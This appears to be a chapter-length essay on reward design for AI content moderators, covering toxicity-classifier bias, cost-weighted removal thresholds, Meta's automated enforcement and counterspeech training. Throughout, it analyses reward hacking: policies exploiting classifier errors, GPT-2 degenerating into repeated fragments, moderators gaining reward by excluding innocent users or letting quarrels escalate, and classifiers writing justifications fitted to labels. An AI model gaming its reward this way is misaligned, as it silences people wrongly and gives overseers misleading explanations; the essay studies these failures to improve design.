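A researcher who compares two forums with a flawed toxicity classifier may still get a usable answer if its errors are about equally common in both. But an AI moderator trained on the same scores changes which errors remain by acting on them.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 messages. The classifier correctly flags 100 abusive ones and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, so 23% of the flags are wrong. If the moderator then removes 90 of the abusive messages, 30 of the remaining 40 flags (75%) are wrong. Most of the reward the moderator can still gain would then come from silencing people who did nothing wrong.

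Welbl and colleagues saw this happen at DeepMind in 2021, in a system that wrote text instead of moderating it. They tried three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic: removing high-scoring documents from its training data, discarding high-scoring outputs, and steering the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. They then had it continue harmless prompts, 25 times each. Combining all three methods cut the chance that Perspective would score at least one continuation as toxic from 44% to 1%. Human raters confirmed that the text had improved. But after the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

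The dialect results followed the same pattern. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the original model produced a toxic continuation 72% of the time, against 59% for tweets in what the paper calls White Aligned English. After strict filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%, so the ratio between the dialects grew from about 1.2 to 1.6. Human raters found no clear difference in toxicity between the dialects before or after filtering. Filtering also worsened the model's predictions of African American English more than its predictions of White Aligned English. These results come from filtering data, not reinforcement learning, but rewarding a model for low toxicity scores would tend to have the same effects.

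Training also favors messages that the classifier scores too low. A tool might draft several equally rude rewordings of Ben's message and post the one with the lowest score. If the classifier's errors are random and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score among ten drafts will be about 0.15 too low on average, and among a hundred about 0.25. A training run makes many thousands of attempts, and when the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn it. For example, it might learn to use sarcasm and have Ben write how wonderful it is that some people still find the strength to drive two tram stops.

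Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, show what this can look like when nothing holds the policy back. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write text that a toxicity classifier would score as harmless. Their reward was

R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where r is high for harmless text. The logarithm compares the probability of the text under the trained policy, π, with its probability under the original model, π₀, so the second term penalizes text the original model would have been unlikely to write. Without it, GPT-2 began to repeat fragments such as "prec prec prec". Nobody would call that toxic, and presumably neither did the classifier.

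When a moderator can exclude people, its mistakes also remove the evidence of those mistakes. Once it bans the harmless forum speaker whose messages the classifier rates at 0.4, she writes nothing more that could correct the rating. If developers later retrain the classifier on the messages still visible, the training data will lack her way of writing. If they count removals as examples of abuse, her old messages will reinforce the error.

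Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop in language model training, where Perspective filtered a dialect out of the training text and then scored the finished model, so the score couldn't reveal that the dialect was missing. A researcher who learns that a classifier was biased can at least rescore the old comments, but a forum has no way to rescore comments that members never wrote because they were banned.

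### Remedies and what they cost

One approach is to reduce the bias in the classifier before using it as a reward. Faal and colleagues, who call their version Reinforce-Detoxify, trained a single network on six tasks using Jigsaw's 1.8 million labelled comments: deciding whether a comment is toxic, naming the kind of toxicity, and recognizing mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. A network that has to recognize a mention of Islam separately from an insult should be less likely to confuse the two. This network found 90% of the toxic comments, compared with 71% for the same network trained on toxicity alone, and 89% of its flags were correct, compared with 83%.

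Used as a reward, the debiased classifier cut GPT-2's chance of a toxic continuation from 45% to 2% for prompts about African Americans, and from 37% to 2% for prompts about European Americans. It's hard to credit this large drop to the debiasing. Faal and colleagues reported the classifier's accuracy for all comments together, not for comments about each group, and they didn't train a second GPT-2 with the ordinary classifier for comparison. They also scored the outputs with Perspective, which has the same maker as the training data and uses the same idea of toxicity. The method also needs identity labels, which Jigsaw had for only about 405,000 of the comments, and none of the six tasks deals with dialect.

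Combining several scorers can reduce false flags. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the rate to 1%. This also misses more abuse. If each catches 80%, and their misses are independent too, both will flag only 64%. In practice, the errors may not be independent. Detoxify and Perspective have a common origin, and all five services in *Lost in Moderation* shared several weaknesses. When two scorers make the same mistake, requiring agreement doesn't remove it, and the agreement makes it look better supported.

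A language model can act as a judge, reading the thread and the platform rules before it scores a message. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 this way on 95 Reddit communities, giving it each community's rules and 1,000 comments, half of which human moderators had removed. It agreed with the moderators on 64% of the comments in the median community. Agreement was 82% in a forum about films but only 39%, worse than random guessing, in one where people ask scientists questions. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to judges available in 2026.

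The instability they found is more likely to last. With the same prompts and comments, one version of GPT-3.5 caught 63% of removed comments, and a version released three months later caught 40%. A reward based on GPT-3.5 would have become far more lenient without warning.

Newer evidence suggests that such judges also have a dialect bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers. The reward models were 4% less accurate on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English, and often scored the latter higher. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six language models tested favored standard English when continuing text written in the dialect. Altering the models' internal activations shifted that preference more than prompting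 did, so adding "ignore dialect" to a judge's instructions may not be enough. Neither paper measured toxicity ratings, but a judge with this preference could easily score a message as ruder than it is because of its grammar. Reading whole threads also takes more computing time and requires storing more about who said what to whom.

Community-specific labels address a different weakness, that people disagree about what is acceptable. On a Reddit forum for adult images, more than two thirds of GPT-3.5's errors were false positives, often because it flagged the sexual content that the forum exists to share. Labels from the forum's own members would correct that. But collecting them is a lot of work for a small community, since having five raters label 2,000 comments takes 10,000 judgments, and the labels become outdated as norms change. They also reflect only the views of current members. If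 a forum has already driven out its speakers of African American English, the remaining members will decide whether the dialect sounds rude.

Some designers would prefer to measure the qualities they want more of. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) provides labels for whether a comment belongs in a healthy conversation, and separate labels for hostility, sarcasm, condescension and dismissiveness. A designer could go further and reward reasoning or curiosity, say with a score between 0 and 1 for each visible message. Unlike a flat bonus, this should give little reward for continuing a quarrel. But a visible threat would add about 0 instead of lowering the reward, so the designer still needs a penalty, and with it an exclusion threshold. A reasoning scorer might also favor people who write long, formal sentences over someone who says in four words that the tram has steps.

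Whatever goes into the reward, the developer needs a held-out scorer that is used only for evaluation. If toxicity falls sharply on the moderator's own scorer but only slightly on the held-out one, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues used one classifier to discard outputs and Perspective to evaluate the rest. However, the first classifier was trained on Civil Comments, so the two were related, and the human raters provided a more independent check.

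Human ratings are the main expense. In the dialect comparison, Welbl and colleagues collected ratings for 100 outputs per condition. The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, and halving those errors would take four times as many ratings. Raters also need to see a sample of what the moderator removed, because wrongful removals don't appear among the visible messages. If the team keeps choosing the version of the moderator that does best on the held-out scorer, that scorer slowly becomes another training target, and the team will need a new one.

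## Pricing mistakes when the moderator decides what to remove

Even with a well-tested scorer, a moderator that removes messages can make two kinds of mistakes. It can silence somebody who broke no rule, which is a false positive, or leave a violation up for its target to read, which is a false negative, or miss. Removing more messages means fewer misses but more false positives, so the designer has to decide how many false positives are as bad as one miss. That ratio determines how sure the moderator must be that a message breaks the rules before removing it.

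### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a message breaks the platform rules, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the moderator removes the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the message up, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Removal is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

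which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If both mistakes count equally, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss counts as much as five wrongful removals, the threshold falls to 1/6 (about 0.17), and the moderator should remove many messages that are probably acceptable. If a wrongful removal counts as much as five misses, the threshold rises to 0.83. The *Call of Duty* monitoring reward has the same structure, with weights of c and 1 − c, which is why its threshold was c.

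This reward avoids the worst fault of the toxicity penalty, because a moderator that muted everyone would incur a penalty of c_FP for every acceptable message it blocked. But if the penalty for misses is high enough, the moderator can still get a higher reward by blocking a large share of messages.

The rule also requires true probabilities. A toxicity score can't be used directly as p, since a Perspective score of 0.7 could correspond to a probability of about 11% on a mostly civil forum. And if a classifier overestimates the risk for one dialect, the same threshold is stricter for the people who speak it.

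### What a price does to 10,000 messages

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 messages, 200 of which are violations. A loose rule, with a low threshold, catches 190 violations and wrongly removes 784 acceptable messages, or 8% of them. A strict rule catches 140 violations and wrongly removes 98 acceptable messages, or 1%. The table gives each rule's total penalty at three different weights for a missed violation, counting each wrongful removal as 1.

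| Rule | Misses | Wrongful removals | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Strict | 60 | 98 | 158 | 398 | 1,298 |
| Loose | 10 | 784 | 794 | 834 | 984 |

The loose rule prevents 50 more misses but makes 686 more wrongful removals, so it is better only if a miss counts for more than 686/50, or about 14, wrongful removals. If the loose rule removes everything the strict one does, it also removes 736 other messages, of which 50 (6.8%) are violations. The threshold formula gives the same 6.8% when a miss counts for 13.7 wrongful removals.

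Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The strict rule is 98.4% accurate, but removing nothing would still be 98% accurate, because nearly every message is acceptable. Accuracy also counts a missed threat and a deleted joke as equally bad.

The rarer violations are, the worse a miss must be, relative to a wrongful removal, to justify the loose rule. If only 20 of the 10,000 messages were violations and both rules kept their error rates, the loose rule would catch 5 more violations than the strict one and wrongly remove about 700 more messages. A miss would then have to be about 140 times as bad as a wrongful removal to justify using the loose rule. A platform that copies a threshold from a hostile forum to a friendly one will silence far more people for each violation it catches.

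There is no formula for how large each penalty should be. A missed death threat is worse than a missed swear word, so a designer can set a separate penalty for each rule. The penalty for a false positive also depends on the sanction. Suppose the penalty is 1 for wrongly removing a post, 20 for leaving a threatening account open, and 100 for wrongly banning someone. The moderator should then ban an account only when the probability that it is threatening is above 100/120, or 83%. If the penalty for missing the threatening post is also 20, the threshold for removing that post is only about 5%.

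Designers can easily overlook what happens after a wrongful removal. Suppose one in ten people whose acceptable messages are removed leaves the forum, and each would have written another 50 messages. For each wrongful removal, the forum then loses the removed message and, on average, five future ones. If each lost message counts as 1, c_FP is 6. If a miss counts as 5, the removal threshold should be 0.55, not the 0.17 that results from ignoring departures.

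### Rewarding Meta's classifiers for correct labels

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data. The model receives the content, the policy and sometimes details of the account, and it reasons step by step before giving a label. The basic reward depends only on whether that label matches an expert's. The team trained with GRPO but left out the penalty for drifting from the original model, because the classifiers did better without it.

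A reward for matching labels penalizes a missed violation and a false alarm equally. The designer can still weight the two mistakes differently afterward by choosing a threshold for the model's probability. Liu and colleagues describe setting this threshold on held-out examples to meet a cost target.

The probabilities were too extreme for adjusting the threshold to work well. The written reasoning usually contains a verdict before the model outputs its label, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.17 would therefore change few decisions, however carefully the designer had set the penalties for mistakes.

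One remedy was to sample several chains of reasoning for the same item and average their probabilities. This brought gains of only 3 to 5 percentage points on one task, with little improvement beyond four samples. Another remedy was to have the model give a first answer, answer narrower questions about the evidence, and then give a final label. On a different task, this raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%, with the threshold set so that nine in ten flags were correct.

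Training with the label-only reward also shortened the model's explanations from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained little more than the answer. The reward scored only the label, so the model could drop its reasoning without lowering its reward.

At the same time, Liu and colleagues measured a lower rate of factual errors, using other language models to check the explanations for claims that the policy didn't support. But an explanation with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, just as a forum's total toxicity falls when its members stop posting. If one claim in ten is false, cutting an explanation from ten claims to two reduces the average number of errors from 1 to 0.2, even though each claim is just as likely to be false.

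Liu and colleagues concluded that the model had not become better grounded in the policy and was increasingly writing justifications to fit the label. Training it first on worked examples kept the explanations orderly but led to more factual errors. A user whose post was removed, or a reviewer handling the appeal, could easily mistake such an explanation for the actual reason.

Their solution was a shaped reward, which combines several signals:

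R = ¼ (R_acc + R_fmt + R_len + R_rub).

R_acc rewards the correct label, R_fmt the required format, and R_len an explanation within a target range of lengths. R_rub rewards reasoning that meets a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the model compared two profile pictures correctly. The rubric score comes from a language model or human annotations. If all four parts run from 0 to 1, a response with the wrong label but full marks on the other three could still earn 0.75, so the reward depends heavily on whether the rubric catches bad reasoning.

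The table shows results on one task for two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Recall is the share of violations the classifier catches, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Model | Measure | Label and format | With length | With length and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Recall | 0.58 (0.47–0.68) | 0.61 (0.48–0.75) | 0.71 (0.59–0.83) |
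| Qwen 3 8B | Precision | 0.43 (0.34–0.52) | 0.41 (0.30–0.54) | 0.54 (0.43–0.67) |
| Qwen 3 8B | F1 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Recall | 0.49 (0.39–0.59) | 0.67 (0.55–0.80) | 0.69 (0.57–0.81) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Precision | 0.46 (0.37–0.55) | 0.45 (0.34–0.57) | 0.54 (0.42–0.67) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | F1 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

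The full reward beat the simplest one on every measure for both models, but the intervals overlap each time, so the true gains could be much smaller. For every 100 violations, the first model caught 58 and raised about 77 false alarms with the simplest reward. With the full reward, it caught 71 and raised about 60 false alarms, which is better no matter how one weighs missed violations against false alarms.

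The length reward is harder to judge. It raised the second model's F1 by 0.07, but F1 doesn't show the tradeoff between misses and wrongful removals. For every 100 violations, the model caught 18 more and raised about 24 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

Even with the full reward, 46% of the flags were wrong. But this is a poor estimate of Meta's error rate in practice. In another experiment, the first model reached an F1 of 0.87 on the same task, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

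They also had the model label each of the 677 items six times, then trained it on only the 61 where its answers disagreed. This gave an F1 of 0.88, about the same as training on all 677. Needing fewer examples would help a small platform, since even Meta's experts produce only a few hundred labels a week. But the method also discards items that the model got wrong every time, on the grounds that they add noise. Some of these may be mislabeled, but others may use satire or an unfamiliar dialect, and a moderator needs to learn from those.

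The shaped reward improves on the label-only reward, but it still scores only the label and the reasoning behind it, not how a removal affects the conversation.

### A bot that pays more for catching violations

The Discord bot built by Yashodha and colleagues penalizes the two kinds of mistake differently. Its voice agent loses 2.5 points for allowing a toxic clip and 1.5 for muting a clean one, because they wanted to discourage misses more than wrongful mutes. The threshold for muting also depends on what the agent would have earned by acting correctly. Allowing a clean clip earns 1 point, so wrongly muting it leaves the agent 2.5 points worse off. Muting a mildly toxic clip earns 2, so missing it leaves the agent 4.5 points worse off, or 1.8 times as much. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by muting when the probability that a clip is mildly toxic, rather than clean, exceeds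 2.5/7, or about 0.36.

The rewards for kicking people off the server are more worrying. Kicking an innocent speaker earns −3, only 1.5 points less than muting one, while kicking a severely toxic speaker earns 1.3 points more than muting one. If a clip is either clean or severely toxic, kicking has a higher expected reward than muting once the probability of severe toxicity exceeds 1.5/2.8, or about 0.54. Nearly half of the people kicked close to that threshold would be innocent. The live bot limits this risk with a hand-written rule that mutes users for their first two violations.

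The voice agent's 97.5% accuracy leaves out most of the mistakes such a bot would make. The agent was tested on synthetic toxicity scores, so the figure measures how well it chooses an action once it has a score. The classifier that produces the real scores correctly classified only 84.2% of 85 test recordings. At the setting used in the live bot, it flagged 85.6% of toxic recordings and 17.9% of harmless ones. The image classifier flagged 76% of hateful memes and 31.3% of harmless ones.

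If 200 of 10,000 voice clips were toxic and those rates held, the voice classifier would correctly flag about 171 clips and wrongly flag about 1,754. An agent that acted on every flag would penalize about ten harmless clips for each toxic one.

The synthetic data also makes some of the baselines easy to beat. Yashodha and colleagues compared the agent with policies that acted at random, always muted or always allowed. Only about a quarter of the samples are clean, so always allowing is right about 25% of the time. On the server with 200 toxic clips, the same policy would be right 98% of the time and would beat the agent's headline figure. The researchers acknowledge the gap between training and real use and plan to switch to real labeled recordings.

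### Pricing a miss by how many people see it

*Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) describes an earlier way to connect the reward to what happens on the platform, Facebook's Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO). The company began using it on its hate speech classifiers that year. Engineers had been training classifiers to predict labels well, while a separate system decided whether to delete a post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. A classifier could therefore do well on its test by catching posts that hardly anyone would see. RIO instead used live measurements of how well the system kept people from seeing hate speech. When Facebook announced RIO, it had deployed only the part that selects training examples and was still working on the rest, including a simulator of the enforcement system.

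The idea is to penalize each miss according to how many people see the post. Suppose each view of a violation adds a penalty equal to 0.01 wrongful removals. For a post that 10 people will see, the penalty for a miss is 0.1 and the removal threshold is 0.91. For a post that 1,000 people will see, the penalty is 10 and the threshold is 0.09. The moderator would then remove popular posts on slight suspicion, unless the designer also raised the penalty for wrongly removing something many people wanted to read. The announcement acknowledges that a false positive can cut someone off from friends or their community, but it doesn't explain how the reward counted that harm.

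### The dispute over Meta's automated enforcement

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the systems as tools built on large language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that AI will take the lead only where it has consistently beaten existing methods in all the company's tests, and that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

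According to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One employee said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

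In its main reply, Meta claims that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reproduces the statement in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (Infobae, 2026) points out that these figures come from internal tests and that nobody has independently checked them. Infobae found no account of how Meta ran the tests, which languages they covered or what counted as a mistake.

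That last omission matters because total mistakes can fall while wrongful removals rise. Suppose human reviewers catch 160 of 200 violations and wrongly remove 60 acceptable posts, making 100 mistakes. An AI system that catches 176 of the violations and wrongly removes 63 acceptable posts makes 87 mistakes. It makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations, but it silences more innocent people. If Meta counted only wrongful removals as mistakes, its result would be much better news for users.

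The number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions. A system with a 13% lower error rate that makes twice as many decisions will make 74% more mistakes. So Meta's figures could be correct even if users experience more wrongful removals than before.

The *New York Times*, in a report that the news site Infobae published in Spanish, described the case of Camille Hanson, an online English teacher with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. After the newspaper asked about five blocked accounts, Meta admitted that it had blocked two by mistake, including Hanson's. It said that hackers had taken over two others and used them to break child safety rules, and that it had a legitimate reason to block the fifth.

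Meta's spokesman also said older AI tools had blocked all five accounts. The cases therefore show that automated enforcement can go badly wrong and that an appeal may not correct it, but they don't test the claim about the newer systems. They also can't provide an error rate, because there are only five and a newspaper selected them.

On 25 November, the *Guardian* published further warnings from Meta employees, who said the systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users had more trouble reaching anyone who could help. The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates, but researchers have found similar problems with context in other classifiers.

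Outside counts are difficult to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta. Even 514 is a sharp rise, though some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report. The count also doesn't show how many decisions were wrong or how many were made by AI. Meta, for example, attributes most of the account removals in Brazil to court orders or election rules.

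None of these reports links the bans to a training reward. According to The Decoder's summary, the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. If so, they may have inherited the reviewers' balance between misses and wrongful removals. Liu and colleagues used production data, but they don't say that their classifiers now enforce rules on live accounts. Arab48 reports that employees described a mixture of language models and older classifiers in which even insiders struggle to trace the cause of a decision. Badly chosen penalties for mistakes are one possible cause of the bans, along with hacked accounts, outdated tools and too few staff.

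The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found serious problems with both kinds of mistake. Its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban him permanently. But Meta had failed to review either threat promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

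The case also drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who said Meta had banned them for no reason they could understand. Many said they had been accused of posting child abuse material. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so we can't estimate a false positive rate from the number of comments either. The Board was concerned that Instagram had few penalties between blocking live broadcasts and a permanent ban, which makes penalties less proportionate and each mistake more harmful. Because this was a pilot case, the Board issued general principles and made no formal recommendations.

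One of those principles is that an appeal is ineffective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. This affects how mistakes are measured as well as how fairly users are treated. If a platform counts a false positive only when an appeal succeeds, a process that rejects nearly every appeal will make the moderator look nearly perfect, and a reward based on that count will barely penalize wrongful removals. In Repro Uncensored's records, only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented response. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits of how the models perform, with people involved in retraining them. For the penalty on wrongful removals to be meaningful, those audits would have to include removed posts that users never appealed.

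## Rewarding what happens in the rest of the conversation

A classifier's job ends when it labels a message, so its reward can come at once. When a moderator speaks in a thread, its reward has to wait until people react. Suppose it asks Ben what somebody who can't manage the tram steps should do. He may answer, Ana may answer him, and the first sign that the question helped may come eight messages later. By then a friend of Ana's may have joined in, and the moderator may have spoken twice more. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which action deserves credit or blame for a later result the credit assignment problem.

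### When the reward arrives

A designer can keep a reward for each message and add them up in the return. With γ = 0.9, the eighth message after the question then counts about half as much as the first. The frequent rewards speed up learning. But the return credits the question with everything that followed, including the arrival of Ana's friend. A toxicity penalty on each message also still gives the moderator a reason to exclude people.

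The designer can instead give one reward at the end, say 1 if the thread finishes civilly with Ana and Ben both still in it, and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is much closer to the forum's goal, but it gives only one number for the whole thread. If the moderator spoke three times and the thread ended well, the update makes all three interventions more likely, even if one of them annoyed everybody. Separating the effects of the interventions takes many threads. Suppose a question raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 800 threads with the question and 800 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

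The designer can also train a model on old threads to predict how a thread will end, and use its prediction as the reward as soon as the moderator has spoken. This avoids waiting for the thread to end and exposing live users to a half-trained moderator. However, the predictor's mistakes become part of the reward, just as a toxicity classifier's would, and the actual outcome is never used to correct them. PPO also uses a learned prediction, but it compares that prediction with what actually happened, so a wrong prediction mostly slows training down.

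Credit assignment is also a problem within a single reply. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots that pick each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. A reward for the conversation is spread over dozens of these choices, most of which didn't affect it. So they trained two levels of the chatbot together, one that chose the gist of each reply and one that chose the words. Training both levels was no better than training the word choices alone at reducing toxicity, which depends largely on single words, but it did help the chatbot avoid repeating what it had said in earlier turns.

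A moderator's reward usually depends on how the conversation goes, so it makes sense to train the choice of what kind of message to send and leave the wording to a language model. In *ProMediConv*, for example, the planner chooses among 11 mediation strategies instead of 20,000 words.

### Training replies on a predicted outcome

Counterspeech challenges a hateful comment with a reply instead of removing the comment. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024), Hong, Blanco and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to write counterspeech, and rewarded it based on the conversation each reply was expected to lead to. They thought it difficult and arguably unethical to test machine-written replies on real users, so they predicted the outcomes from old Reddit threads.

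They used two outcomes. One is the incivility of the conversation after the reply:

S = αU − (1 − α)C

U is the sum of the square roots of each person's uncivil comment count, and C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, ten uncivil comments from ten people count for 10, while ten from one person count for about 3.2, so a pile-on counts as worse than one persistent user. Hong and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives an uncivil comment four times the weight of a civil one. They then sorted the threads into low, medium and high incivility.

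The other outcome is what the hateful user does next. He can return with a comment that isn't hateful, stay away, or return with more hate.

Hong and colleagues trained one classifier to predict each outcome, using threads from 39 Reddit communities likely to contain abuse. Each classifier reads only the hateful comment and the reply, and neither is good. When the incivility classifier predicted low incivility, it was right 32% of the time. The other caught only 20% of hateful returns. Its F1 on non-hateful returns was 0.61, lower than the 0.66 it would have scored by predicting a non-hateful return every time. Much better predictions may not be possible, since the rest of the thread also depends on who the people are and what else they have said to each other. Hong and colleagues argue that the classifiers are still good enough to compare two replies, a task on which earlier work reached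 an F1 of 0.66 to 0.75.

Training then repeated the same steps many times. The model wrote a reply to a hateful comment, the classifier predicted the outcome, and the prediction earned a reward r of 2 for the best outcome, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. PPO updated the model to raise

R = r − β × KL.

### What the KL term does

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single reply, training estimates it with the same log-ratio of probabilities that kept GPT-2 from repeating "prec prec prec". If the original model would write a reply once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model writes it once in 10, the estimate is the natural log of 100, about 4.6. Hong and colleagues start β at 0.1, which makes the penalty 0.46. Moving from a medium to a low incivility prediction adds 1 to the reward, which more than offsets the penalty.

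When an episode consists of one action, the policy with the highest expected R has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

That is, training multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that a reference moderator, perhaps one that imitates a forum's volunteers, bans people in 2% of cases, and that a ban earns 1 point more than any other action. The best policy then bans people in about 5% of cases if β = 1, and in 99.8% if β = 0.1.

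A KL penalty can therefore limit the effect of a reward that favors suppression, but only if β is large relative to the rewards, and it doesn't correct the reward. It also preserves the habits of the reference policy, so if the volunteers banned people too readily, the penalty would pull the moderator toward doing the same even when the reward favored patience. In Hong and colleagues' system, the penalty has the narrower purpose of keeping the replies readable.

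### When the same classifier trains and grades

The table compares four ways of producing replies. The first two columns of figures come from the classifiers. The last two come from two graduate assistants, who rated 50 replies from each of three methods without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Predicted low incivility | Predicted non-hateful return | Suitable | Likely to be effective |
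|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% | not rated | not rated |
| Prompt for civility, keep the best of ten | 86% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| Imitate an existing set of counterspeech | 23% | 48% | 80% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning for low incivility | 77% | 71% | 74% | 72% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the share of replies that the classifiers predicted would lead to low incivility. Having the model write ten replies and keeping the one the classifier scored highest did better still. But the same classifiers had also supplied the reward and picked the best of the ten replies.

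The human ratings put the three methods in the opposite order. The raters thought the imitated counterspeech was most likely to work, although the classifier rated it no better than the plain prompt. Searching for high scores may have turned up replies that the classifier overrates. Another possible explanation is that many of the best-of-ten replies were essays, letters or whole scripts, which nobody would post in a thread. The samples are small, and the raters were guessing at effectiveness. They agreed on only 64% of those judgments before discussing them.

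Other results also suggest that the classifiers were a poor guide. The model Hong and colleagues trained for non-hateful returns scored 62% on that outcome, while the one they trained for low incivility scored 71%. They also tried reinforcement learning on a model that had first learned to imitate crowd workers' replies. Its replies then varied so little that the ratio of different words to total words rounded to zero, yet they scored higher than the human replies on an automatic measure of text quality, at 0.80 against 0.74. One reply that the raters marked as bad apologized and declined to engage with the comment.

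### What a departure earns

The moderator gets the middle reward, 1, when a hateful user never comes back. If a reply has probability p of bringing him back civilly and q of bringing him back hatefully, its expected reward is 1 + p − q. A reply that is certain to drive him away gets 1, so a reply that might bring him back scores higher only if he is more likely to return civilly than hatefully.

Suppose the moderator's reward is 2 for a civil return, 1 for a departure and 0 for a hateful return. If an honest question has a 30% chance of a civil return, a 40% chance of a hateful one and a 30% chance of a departure, its expected reward is 0.9. A crushing put-down that reliably drives the user away earns 1. If the designer lowers the reward for a departure to 0.5, the question earns 0.75 and the put-down 0.5. In general, if the reward for a departure is L, the question has the higher expected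 reward when the civil share of returns is above L/2. Setting L to 0 would make the moderator try to draw every user back, however slim the chance of a civil answer, and the people those users insult would suffer for it.

The classifiers' predictions suggest that the trained model didn't learn to drive people away. Before training, the average reward was about 0.91, so driving away every hateful user, for a reward of 1 each, would have raised it. After training for non-hateful returns, the average was about 1.39, and predicted departures had fallen from 1,422 to 408. But the classifier missed four out of five hateful returns in its own test, so the model could fairly easily get a prediction that a user would return without being hateful. A reward based on what users really did might have taught the model different behavior. Hong and colleagues' model could only write replies. With the same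 reward, a moderator that could ban users would be guaranteed a 1 for every ban.

The incivility measure gives more credit for departures. Suppose the hateful user would have written four more uncivil comments, which add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to S. If he leaves, they add 0. If he stays and writes four civil comments instead, S falls by 0.4. Driving him away therefore achieves 80% of the improvement that changing his mind would. A bystander who leaves instead of writing one civil comment raises S by only 0.2, so the measure barely reflects the loss of people who were behaving well. Both losses can go unmeasured when the thread stays in the same incivility class.

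### Paying for improvement

Some threads are heated before the moderator arrives, and it seems unfair to penalize the moderator for that. The reward could depend on the change in toxicity rather than its level, but this is risky if the moderator is rewarded when toxicity falls and not penalized when it rises.

If a moderator is rewarded for the size of every drop in toxicity, a thread whose messages score 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 earns it 0.6 twice, or 1.2. A thread that stays at 0.2 earns it nothing. The moderator therefore gains from quarrels, and it can do so without starting them, by waiting to step in. If it steps in when a thread reaches 0.4 and brings it down to 0.2, it earns 0.2, but if it waits until the thread reaches 0.8, it earns 0.6.

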